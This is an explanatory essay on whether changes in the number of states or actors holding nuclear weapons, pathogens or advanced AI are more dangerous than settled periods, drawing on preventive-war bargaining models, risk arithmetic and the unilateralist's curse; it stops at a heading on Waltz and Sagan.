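# Stability when control of dangerous technologies passes between few and many actors

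## What a change in the number of holders is, and how its danger can be compared

Some technologies let whoever controls them kill on a very large scale. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, engineered pathogens are another, and many researchers and officials now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Control of such a technology usually begins with one government or laboratory. It may then spread to others, as nuclear weapons spread from the United States alone to nine states today. Occasionally the number of holders falls, as when South Africa dismantled its bombs. The question here is whether these transitions are more dangerous than the arrangements before and after them.

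People often mistake two answers about how many holders are safest for answers about how dangerous it is to change the number. The more common answer is that fewer holders are safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, holds that all nations share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors. The political scientist Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, credits the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties with keeping the number of nuclear states to nine, when many had feared dozens. The rival answer is that more holders make everyone more careful, because each can punish an attack. Its best-known defence is Kenneth Waltz's, in his debate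 with Scott Sagan.

Both answers compare one settled arrangement with another and leave out the transition between them. Even if a world of ten nuclear states were exactly as peaceful as a world of one, getting there could be bloody. The sole holder might bomb a rival's factories before the rival had a weapon (a preventive attack, meant to stop someone growing stronger later), and a newcomer might guard its first few weapons badly. A quiet transition could also lead to a permanently worse world.

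A *holder* is a state, organisation or person able to use the technology to cause large-scale harm. A country that hosts American nuclear bombs but cannot use them without American release is not a holder. Neither is a threshold state, one that could build a weapon quickly but has not done so, although its neighbours may treat it almost as if it were. *Spread* is a change from few holders to many, and *consolidation* is a change from many to few, one or none. Trager points out that it may be much harder to destroy existing capabilities, and to stop people from using what they already know, than to prevent spread in the first place. A *transition* is the period in which the number of holders, or their relative strength, is changing.

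That definition already contains two quantities, and a further one often moves with them.

A change in the number of holders is the easiest to see. Relative strength can shift while the number stays the same. There were two nuclear powers from 1949 to 1952, but the Soviet Union went from a single test device to a small stock of bombs, and American planners had to revise the damage they expected from a war. Ease of entry can also change before anyone new enters. Trager gives an example from biology. In 2012 Dutch researchers showed that relatively common laboratory techniques could make the H5N1 influenza virus far more contagious, and some high schools now teach the gene-editing method CRISPR. Trager suggests that only the leaders of the nuclear states could have caused a global catastrophe during the Cold War, whereas many individuals have that potential today. Where entry is this easy,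 the number of holders is an estimate of how many people have the skill, which is much less precise than a count of known holders.

### The count of nuclear-armed states

Nuclear weapons are the one case in which something like a list exists, and even there several of the dates are guesses.

| Date | Change | Holders afterwards | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | 1 | Firm |
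| 1949 | Soviet Union | 2 | Firm (first test) |
| 1952 | United Kingdom | 3 | Firm (first test) |
| 1960 | France | 4 | Firm (first test) |
| 1964 | China | 5 | Firm (first test) |
| About 1967 | Israel | 6 | Uncertain; Israel has never declared its weapons |
| 1974 | India | 7 | Test firm; usable weapons probably came years later |
| About 1980 | South Africa | 8 | Uncertain; a secret programme |
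| About 1987 | Pakistan | 9 | Uncertain; first tests in 1998 |
| About 1990 | South Africa dismantles its weapons | 8 | Approximate |
| 1991 | Soviet Union breaks up, leaving weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia | 8, or 11 by location | Date firm, count disputed |
| 1996 | Last of those weapons reach Russia | 8 | Firm |
| 2006 | North Korea | 9 | Test firm; a device may have existed earlier |

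The total briefly rises to eleven only if states are counted by where the warheads were. Moscow kept the means of launching them, so on the definition above the three new republics were at most partial holders. The total today is probably the same as in the late 1980s, but comparing only the two totals would miss that South Africa has left the group and North Korea has joined it.

The uncertain dates matter because they fall in years when a preventive attack is still conceivable. Most of the states that acquired nuclear weapons after the first five went through such a period, when rivals suspected a weapon but were not sure of it. By contrast, the world knew about each of the five powers that had tested by 1964 within weeks of its first test. Even when the Soviet Union tested in secret in August 1949, the United States detected the fallout and announced the test the following month.

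### What "stability" can mean

In nuclear strategy, "stability" in its narrow sense means that no side has a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to enlarge its arsenal for fear that the other side will. Officials also use the word for the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and sometimes for an international situation in which any war is unlikely. When comparing transitions with settled periods, it is better to name the bad outcome than to speak of stability in general. There are at least five such outcomes: war between holders, use of the weapon against anyone at all, accident, theft, and domination of everyone else by one holder.

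The risks of war between holders, use of the weapons, accident and theft do not all rise and fall together as the number of holders changes. A single holder has no other holder to fight, but it can still use its weapons, and the only use of nuclear weapons in war, in August 1945, came when there was a single holder. The number of pairs that could fight grows faster than the number of holders, since *n* holders make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two holders make one pair, five make ten and nine make thirty-six. Most of those pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the opportunities for war. Accident and theft depend more on how many weapons and storage sites there are, and on who guards them, than on how many states hold them. Lowering one risk can also raise another, since two holders who are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons may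 feel freer to fight small wars.

People who answer that "fewer is safer" most easily overlook the risk of domination. Bostrom grants that the remedies he discusses, stronger policing and stronger global governance, have "very serious potential downsides", but says almost nothing about them because they are already well known. A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that more governance has always brought problems as well as advantages, and that anyone thinking about the far future should look for new examples of both. Trager's proposal for autonomous weapons has the same problem on a smaller scale. He sees a case for authorising a few actors to develop and even stockpile them, so that those few have a reason to police everybody else. He would add security guarantees for states that abstain, because the licensed few could threaten the rest.

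### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk*, which other writers call a transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since if nobody deflects them, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029. A step risk does not generally grow with the length of the step. The entry concludes that there is a general reason to end state risks soon, but no general reason to hurry or delay a step.

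*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the two on one scale, treating nuclear war as a state risk and the arrival of AI far beyond human ability as a step risk. Its guess is that such an AI, had it arrived in 2022, would have carried a 50% chance of existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something as final), and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. For nuclear war, it uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century, or about 0.001% a year. On those figures, delaying the AI by a year reduces the step risk by about a thousand times as much as it adds in nuclear risk. The paper describes its AI numbers as very uncertain. The nuclear figure is also small partly because it excludes wars that civilisation could recover from, even one that killed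 a hundred million people.

A change in the number of holders fits neither category cleanly. Some of its danger comes all at once, for instance on the day when custody of an arsenal passes from one government to another. But a rival's temptation to attack an unfinished weapons programme lasts as long as the programme stays vulnerable, so six years of vulnerability are worse than two. A transition is therefore better pictured as a stretch of years with a higher yearly risk, plus perhaps one or two brief moments of added danger.

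The total risk of a period depends on its length as well as its yearly risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the chance of disaster in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A five-year transition at 2% a year has a total risk of 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. A settled arrangement lasting fifty years at 0.5% a year has a total risk of 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Each year of the transition is four times as dangerous as a settled year, but the settled period has more than twice the total risk because it lasts ten times as long. About twenty settled years have the same total risk as the whole transition.

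The question "are transitions more dangerous?" can be about danger per year or about accumulated danger. Danger per year matters to a government in the middle of a transition, which must decide how alert to be. A government deciding whether to permit, prevent or reverse a spread needs to know the accumulated danger, including whatever comes after the transition. With the same invented numbers, the total over fifty-five years is about 24% if there is no transition and the danger stays at 0.5% a year. Five bad years followed by a return to 0.5% bring it to about 30%. If the new arrangement turns out safer than the old one, at 0.3% a year, the total falls to about 22%, and the transition was worth making. If it turns out slightly worse, at 0.7%, the total is about 36%, and the lasting change has added more danger than the transition itself. Whether a transition adds to the accumulated danger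 can therefore depend on a difference of 0.2 percentage points a year, which is far too small to detect in the historical record.

Trager similarly argues that long-term safety under nuclear deterrence requires an extremely low yearly risk of destruction, because a 1% yearly chance compounds to more than 99.99% over a thousand years, and that the decades since 1945 give only weak confidence that the risk is low enough. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the probability of eighty years without one would still have been about 45%.

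### What a fair historical test needs

The same scarcity of events limits any test of transitions. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the count is zero for every later transition and every settled period. If the record contained twenty transition years, each with a 2% risk of nuclear use, the chance of seeing no use would still be about two in three. Historians and statisticians therefore use more common events, such as crises, attacks on nuclear sites, conventional wars and near-accidents. These provide some evidence, but converting a crisis rate into a risk of catastrophe requires judgement.

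A test using those substitutes first needs a comparison period. A count of three crises in five years for a new nuclear state means little without knowing how many it had in the previous five years, and how many similar states had without the bomb. Choosing the comparison is difficult, since governments seek nuclear weapons largely because they already have dangerous enemies. A rivalry that was violent both before and after the bomb is poor evidence that having the bomb, or acquiring it, caused the violence. Comparing the same two rivals before, during and after the change removes some of this problem, but a worsening quarrel could still have prompted both the weapon and the fighting.

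A transition also needs a start and an end that are fixed before anyone looks at the results. Pakistan shows how the choice of dates can change those results. A five-year transition that starts in about 1987, when Pakistan could probably assemble a weapon, ends well before its 1999 war with India at Kargil, while one that starts with the 1998 tests includes that war. Ending the transition when an entrant gets a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, fits the theory better, but outsiders often cannot tell when that happened. If shifts in relative strength count as well as shifts in number, most of the Cold War becomes one long transition, with hardly any settled period left to compare it with.

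The choice of cases can also bias the comparison. Accounts of the subject mention Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor far more often than the nuclear weapons programmes that Yugoslavia, South Korea and Brazil gave up without being bombed. A sample of famous crises will make transitions look dangerous whether or not they are, so a fair comparison starts with a list of all the programmes, including the abandoned and uneventful ones. Even a complete list would somewhat understate the danger, because governments hide their accidents and near-misses, and a new and secretive nuclear state can hide them better than most.

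## Models of war over an expected loss of monopoly

Theorists have worked out the preventive attack more fully than any other danger of a transition. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out a gap in this explanation.

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to terms similar to those a war would produce. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, the stronger side would win a war with a probability of 70%, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker. Any division that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. Fearon shows that such a range of bargains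 exists under very broad conditions. A theory that a declining power attacks early because it expects to gain must therefore also explain why the rising power, which wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, does not offer enough concessions to prevent one.

Private information is one of the two main answers Fearon accepts. Governments know things about their own forces that others do not, and they have reasons to bluff. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances against Russia at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate without revealing its plan of attack.

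The other answer is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to use that strength. No court or police force can hold states to their promises. This can happen even when both sides know everything about each other's forces and intentions, and neither wants a war for its own sake. The declining side may fight even if it expects no later attack because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded.

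### A two-period example

A model with two periods is enough to show the logic. In each period, the two sides divide a prize worth 1. The declining side would win a war in the first period with probability *p*₁ and a war in the second with probability *p*₂, at costs to itself of *c*₁ and *c*₂. The winner of a war in the first period takes the whole prize in both periods, so attacking then is worth 2*p*₁ − *c*₁ to the declining side.

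If the declining side stays at peace, the most it can receive in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising side will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is *p*₂ − *c*₂. The declining side therefore attacks if

2*p*₁ − *c*₁ > 1 + *p*₂ − *c*₂.

| Case | *p*₁ | *c*₁ | *p*₂ | *c*₂ | Value of attacking now | Best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
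| Small decline | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| Later war much costlier | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | War |
| Larger fall in the chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | War |
| War costly both now and later | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |

The second case resembles a rival acquiring the bomb. The declining side would still probably win the later war, but it might lose several cities. Because that war would be so destructive, the declining side gains less bargaining power from threatening to fight and must settle for 0.2 in the second period.

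Both sides would still prefer a deal to war. If fighting now also costs the rising side 0.1, war is worth 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it. A treaty giving the declining side 1 now and 0.6 later would be worth 1.6 to that side and 0.4 to the other, which is more than either would get by fighting. But in the second period the rising side can cut the 0.6 to 0.2 without provoking a war, because the declining side could get no more by fighting. The declining side foresees the cut and attacks. Fearon notes that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept a cut, the rising side would not demand one.

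This result depends on several assumptions, the most important of which is that victory now settles both periods. If an attack instead won only the present prize and left the rival free to rebuild, attacking would be worth *p*₁ − *c*₁ plus the later 0.2, and peace would be worth 1 plus the same 0.2. Since *p*₁ − *c*₁ cannot exceed 1, the declining side would never attack. An air raid that delays a programme by a few years lies between these two cases, so the argument applies more strongly to conquest or a change of government than to a raid.

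In the example, the rising side also keeps the entire gain from avoiding the later war. Nuclear war would be terrible for both sides, so the rising side might have to concede more than the minimum. If fear of war raised the declining side's later share from 0.2 to anything above 0.5, the declining side would not attack. How two nuclear powers would divide a dispute is therefore as important as how much a war would hurt them, but much harder to know. The other assumptions are that each side acts as one person, that both agree on the odds and the costs, that the prize can be divided in any proportion, that the later period counts as much as the present one, and that the shift is certain to happen unless there is a war.

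### How large a shift has to be

Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods. A war imposes its cost once, and the winner keeps the prize forever. He writes *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the *rising* side's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* for the declining side's cost of war, and δ for the weight each side gives the next period relative to the present one. The declining side attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². With δ at 0.9, a rise in the rival's chances from 20% to 30% leads to war if the war would cost the declining side less than seven times one period's whole prize. The threshold is so low because the benefits of winning continue forever, while the cost is incurred only once.

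In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. He also states the general rule behind such cases. The most a rising side can credibly offer is everything now, plus whatever remains in later periods after it has taken what it could then win by fighting. War follows if power shifts in one period by more than the surplus the two sides save by staying at peace. In the simplest version, with patient governments and a shift of Δ in the probability of winning, the condition is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys 10% of the prize, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys 25%, the shift must be more than about 33 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

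Under Powell's assumption about the costs of war, a sole nuclear holder would not attack if it expected a very destructive war even against a rival without the bomb. It might attack if it expected to win with few losses, and the temptation is greater because a later war would bring heavier losses. Powell's rule also covers the fear of surprise attack. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f* and being struck first lowers it by *f*, a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the advantage, which amounts to a shift of 2*f*. This could matter to an entrant whose few weapons sit at one or two known sites. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had earlier lived at peace with the same military technology.

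Powell adds a separate reason for a preventive attack, which is the cost of deterrence. A government may be confident that it can deter a rival, but only by paying for large forces year after year, and it may prefer to fight one war instead. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In the first row of the table, the margin for peace is 0.1, so the declining side would choose war if peace required extra military spending worth more than 0.1 over the two periods.

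### Whether the threat of attack stops the programme

In Fearon's and Powell's models, neither state chooses the shift in power, which could come from one country's economy growing faster than the other's. But a government must decide to build a nuclear weapon, and it can foresee that doing so may provoke an attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments of this kind. They find that if the rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of attack deters the state from investing.

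The two-period example shows how. In the second row of the table, suppose the later shift happens only if the weaker side builds a bomb. If it does not build one, it can keep about 0.5 over the two periods, which is what remains after the stronger side receives what it would get from a war. If it builds one openly, it is attacked and gets only 0.3. If it builds one in secret and succeeds, it keeps 0.2 now and takes 0.8 later, for a total of 1.0.

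Secrecy therefore makes war possible again. A state that expects to escape notice may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, so the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence, even when there is no programme. In the example, the stronger side gets 1.5 by attacking. If it holds back, it gets at most 1.7 if there is no programme and 1.2 if there is one. The two choices are equal when it thinks a programme is 40% likely. If its estimates were accurate and it attacked at just over 40%, it would be attacking a state with no programme almost six times in ten. Debs and Monteiro give the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of such an attack.

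The classic commitment problem can still explain preventive war over a neighbour's growing population or economy, because a state cannot easily call off that growth to reassure others, although Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, calls large and rapid shifts of this kind rare. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on Debs and Monteiro's work, therefore goes too far in concluding that the problem cannot explain preventive war. The inability to promise restraint is also part of Debs and Monteiro's own argument, since no one would need to attack the builder of a secret bomb if it could bind itself not to exploit the weapon. Debs and Monteiro add a reason why the shift in power might never begin.

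### How the risk changes as a programme advances

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model the sole holder of a weapon and a rival that is already trying to copy it. Neither knows when the rival will succeed. They find that a large expected shift in power leads to war only if it is also likely to come soon. As an invented example, suppose the sole holder has a 90% chance of winning a war before the rival gets the weapon and a 50% chance afterwards, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Even if the rival concedes the whole prize in the meantime, Bas and Coe's condition makes an attack worthwhile when the rival's chance of success in each period is above about 11%. At 5%, the sole holder does better to wait, although it expects to lose its monopoly eventually.

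A weapons programme's chance of success usually rises as it progresses, and so does the case for attacking it. Suppose the chance is 2% in the first year, 5% in the second, 10% in the third and 20% in every year after that. With the same numbers, the sole holder waits through three years and attacks at the start of the fourth. By then there is a 16% chance that the rival already has the weapon, which Bas and Coe call the rival's luck. When a transition is peaceful, the sole holder may therefore have been willing to fight but waited too long. They think this partly explains why the United States did not act before the Soviet test of 1949, which came earlier than the Americans had expected.

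Their later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), lets the rival choose whether to invest in the weapon and gives the watching state imperfect intelligence. Unless the two reach a non-proliferation deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. It is sometimes surprised by a finished weapon, and it may attack a programme that was further from success than it believed. Bas and Coe prove that no war occurs in the model once the rival has the weapon. The danger is therefore concentrated in the last stage before the number of holders changes, so counting the transition from the first test would leave all of it out.

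Better information seems to prevent war in Debs and Monteiro's model and to cause it in Bas and Coe's 2012 model. In the first, the rival has not yet decided to build, so being watched can deter it. In the second, the rival keeps trying whatever happens, and a sole holder that could follow its progress exactly would know the last safe moment to attack. Both situations occur. Bas and Coe point out that the United States knew about the Soviet programme, and Egypt about the Israeli one, long before either succeeded, so discovery does not always end a programme. An inspection that confirms a state has no programme should make an attack less likely, but one that confirms the state is two months from a bomb could prompt an attack.

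For similar reasons, measures against proliferation can have opposite effects on different states. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the 2016 paper, lists sabotage, missile defence and better means of attack among the measures that may discourage some governments and encourage others. Sabotage, for instance, delays a programme's success and so gives a state watching the programme less reason to attack, which might make it safer to start one.

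Bas and Coe (2012) also consider a case that Fearon does not, a war before anyone has the weapon. If two rivals are both trying to get it and one is much more likely to succeed, the other may prefer to fight at once. It may also fight because it expects a war later anyway, when whoever succeeds first tries to stop the other from catching up. In this case, unlike Fearon's, the fear of a later war is a rational motive. Bas and Coe suggest that Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967 in this way, but acknowledge that this reading is controversial. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a war to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely than a war to prevent one, but that neither is very likely.

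Bas and Coe's clearest example of fighting after a weapon spread involves muskets, which European ships brought to New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. No Māori tribe could control where a ship would land next, and tribes that had just obtained muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the motive was partly preventive, since the other tribes would soon have had muskets too. The model's assumptions fit this case unusually well, because muskets were cheap, their arrival was a matter of chance, and a victory could remove the other side for good. But a tribe that suddenly held a great military advantage also had ordinary reasons to use it, such as land, captives and old grievances, so we cannot tell from the fighting alone how much fear of the future mattered.

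Inequality between the two sides matters as well. Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) is about unequal power, nascent nuclear capability and preventive conflict. The two-period formula gives one reason to expect unequal pairs to be more dangerous. A stronger side has more to lose by waiting and a better chance of winning now. Bas and Coe note that superior conventional forces may count for less once both sides have nuclear weapons. Suppose the bomb lowers the stronger side's chance of winning to 50%, whatever it was before, and war reduces its payoff by 0.1 in either period. A side with a 90% chance of winning now gets 1.7 by attacking and 1.4 from peace, so it attacks. A side with a 60% chance gets 1.1 by attacking and the same 1.4 from peace, so it does not.

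### Why most shifts pass without war

Preventive attacks are much rarer than shifts in power. Bélanger (2018), in a doctoral thesis, remarks that the United States has seldom attacked nuclear facilities to prevent proliferation, even though proliferation threatens a large shift in the balance of power. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons were targeted. The first was a British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Britain and Germany were already at war, so that raid can't test an explanation of why wars begin. Most of the strikes were also far smaller than the decisive war in the models.

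The cost of war accounts for much of this restraint. In Bas and Coe's model, a sole holder attacks only if losing its monopoly would reduce its chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. The same war is therefore harder to justify when less is in dispute. The United States and Britain had little to fight over in 1952, so even a short war would have cost far more than it could win, and the British bomb gave Washington no reason to attack. A model that assumes everything is at stake makes sense for bitter enemies but exaggerates the danger for other pairs.

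War is also less likely when power shifts slowly. If war destroys 10% of the prize, a single fall of 40 percentage points in the declining side's chance of winning meets Powell's condition for war. Eight successive falls of 5 points do not meet it at any step, because the rising side can make a new concession each time. Economic growth usually shifts power gradually. A finished nuclear weapon is more like the single fall, but an entrant with one test device is much weaker than it will be a decade later, so the shift may take longer than the date of a test suggests. Uncertainty often makes war less likely too, since a state that cannot tell whether a rival will succeed has a reason to delay a war whose damage is certain.

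Side payments can sometimes solve the problem. Fearon notes that in the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it. It is doubtful that this would work for a nuclear programme. Bas and Coe argue that ceding land before the weapon arrives would not prevent the later shift in power, and that payments large enough to compensate for that shift would threaten the survival of the state making them. Payments can also weaken the state that makes them. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. Giving up the programme is a more promising concession, but it requires inspections good enough to catch cheating. Bas and Coe's first model assumes that no such agreement can be enforced.

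Alliances hardly appear in this work, because nearly all of these models have only two players. A protector can increase the losses an attacker would expect from attacking an entrant, reassure the declining side that it will not face the stronger rival alone, or restrain its own client. Each of these makes preventive war less attractive in the formula. An alliance could still increase the total danger if it would turn a small war into a general one when deterrence failed, but a two-player model cannot represent this effect.

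The standard historical example of the preventive motive is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have bound itself to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way, so it is hard to argue that the preventive motive alone produced the war. He thinks it made them much more willing to risk war. On this view, a coming shift of power is more a background condition for war than a trigger, and historians often cannot say clearly whether it caused a given war.

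### What the models assume about leaders

The basic model treats each side as one rational actor that weighs the distant future almost as heavily as the present, but actual leaders hold office for only a few years. If the declining side in the second row of the table gives the later period less than half the weight of the present one, it no longer attacks. A government may leave the problem to its successor because it is looking to the next election or because it regards an unprovoked attack as wrong. Other historians of the American monopoly explain Washington's restraint by moral qualms or a lack of military preparation.

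Leaders' private interests can also push towards war. Powell considers a ruling faction that must share the state's gains with its opponents and might lose power to them. Suppose war destroys 10% of the prize, the state has an 80% chance of winning, and the faction out of power always gets a tenth of what the state has. If victory would raise the rulers' chance of staying in office from 50% to 80%, fighting is better for them than any settlement the other state would accept. The rulers therefore choose war even though the country as a whole loses by it. Fearon deliberately leaves irrationality and domestic politics out of his account. He does not think them unimportant, but he first wants to know whether war is possible without them.

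These models show that war is possible without them, and which quantities matter: the size and speed of the shift, its likelihood, the cost of war now and later, and how well each side can see the other's programme. They don't estimate how often war occurs. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single war is much like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. A single case is also weak evidence for the models, because they can fit either outcome. A peaceful transition is consistent with high costs of war, a slow shift, a low estimate of the rival's progress or luck, and a violent one with the opposite values. A case supports the theory only if someone can measure those quantities before knowing the outcome.

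The models of Fearon and of Bas and Coe can explain why a transition might add danger, but they cannot show whether it is more dangerous than the decades that follow. Both assume that after the shift power stops moving, both sides know the balance, and nobody makes a mistake or loses a weapon, so a settled world of two nuclear powers is perfectly safe by assumption.

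## Models and arguments about a growing number of holders

The models of preventive war leave open whether a tenth holder adds as much danger as the second did. Danger might rise with every new holder, or it might level off and even fall as the holders deter one another. It might also be highest at some intermediate number of holders. Both spread and consolidation would then have to pass through that number, and a government that stopped a spread halfway could end up with the most dangerous arrangement.

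### Counting holders

The simplest reasons to expect risk to rise steadily with the number of holders are arithmetical. More holders means more pairs that could fight and more actors who might each use the weapon alone. If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of using the weapon in some period, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% for ten holders and 63% for a hundred. Each additional holder raises the chance by less than the one before, since the total cannot pass 100%. The second holder adds about 0.99 percentage points and the hundredth adds about 0.37.

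This formula keeps *p* fixed while *n* grows, and most of the argument about proliferation is over whether *p* stays fixed. Two holders at 1% each have a combined risk of 1.99%. Nine holders have the same combined risk only if each has a risk of 0.22%, so each must be about four and a half times as safe. If spread halved everyone's risk to 0.5%, the combined risk for nine would still more than double, to 4.4%. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, make the general point that knowing whether each state becomes more or less cautious as others acquire the bomb does not tell us whether deliberate nuclear war becomes more likely. We also need to know how much each state's probability changes, which nobody has measured.

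The formula's assumption that holders act independently is also weak. Suppose ten governments bought the same faulty warning system and would all launch on the same false alarm. The chance of at least one launch would then be 1% instead of the 10% the formula gives, but all ten would launch together. Shared causes make disasters rarer but larger. Retaliation is a different kind of dependence, since it adds strikes after the first without changing the chance of a first strike. If deterrence works at all, each holder's *p* also depends on who else has the weapon. The formula therefore suits accidents at separate sites, or individuals who know nothing of each other, much better than governments that watch one another closely.

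### The unilateralist's curse

Adding holders can increase the danger even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic nation thus decides for everybody, and the more nations there are, the more mistaken the most optimistic one is likely to be.

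In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each agent estimates an action's true value with a random error. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, a single agent will wrongly think it beneficial 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake rises to about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Agents who all rely on the same intelligence report are less exposed to the curse, though they will tend to be wrong together.

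According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. The spread of a secret can therefore lead to further spread, because each new party that learns it might decide to make it public.

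An agent who understands the problem can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. If the values of possible actions and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1, the best policy for two agents is for each to act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 0.54. For four agents, the threshold rises to 1. A majority vote among those able to act works even better, if they can find one another and will accept the result.

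The same arithmetic applies when any one agent can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify. If a disarmament treaty needed ratification by nine holders, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, it would have a 61% chance of failing. Having more holders therefore makes consolidation harder as well as misuse more likely.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that the historical record favours people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a test of their principle against history might go against it, but they suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have made extra independence useful. The objection is strong for dissidents and whistleblowers, but much weaker for a lone decision to release a pathogen, where the mistake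 could be irreversible.

### When the holders are individuals

When very many people have the means to cause mass destruction, it is unsafe to assume that all of them mean well. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

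The residual makes the number of holders decisive. Suppose one potential holder in a million would use the weapon in this way. Nine holders chosen at random would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a person, while ten million would include about ten on average. National leaders are not chosen at random, and they could be more or less dangerous than a random group, because winning office screens out some dangerous people and attracts others.

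The number of holders a world can tolerate also depends on how much harm one of them can do. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. Most cities would probably survive if the result were one bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons, but if it were a pathogen, one successful group could kill billions with a single release.

Bostrom describes a different vulnerability that requires only two holders, in which ordinary self-interest favours striking first. He imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy weapons over a much wider area, and neither side could detect a launch in time to respond. Only the side that struck first would survive. Reducing the number of holders from nine to two would not solve this problem.

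He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his account, a period of vulnerability begins when the dangerous method is discovered and ends only if someone finds an affordable defence or the method becomes infeasible again. The spread of the method to millions of individuals may therefore never be followed by a calmer period.

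### Waltz and Sagan

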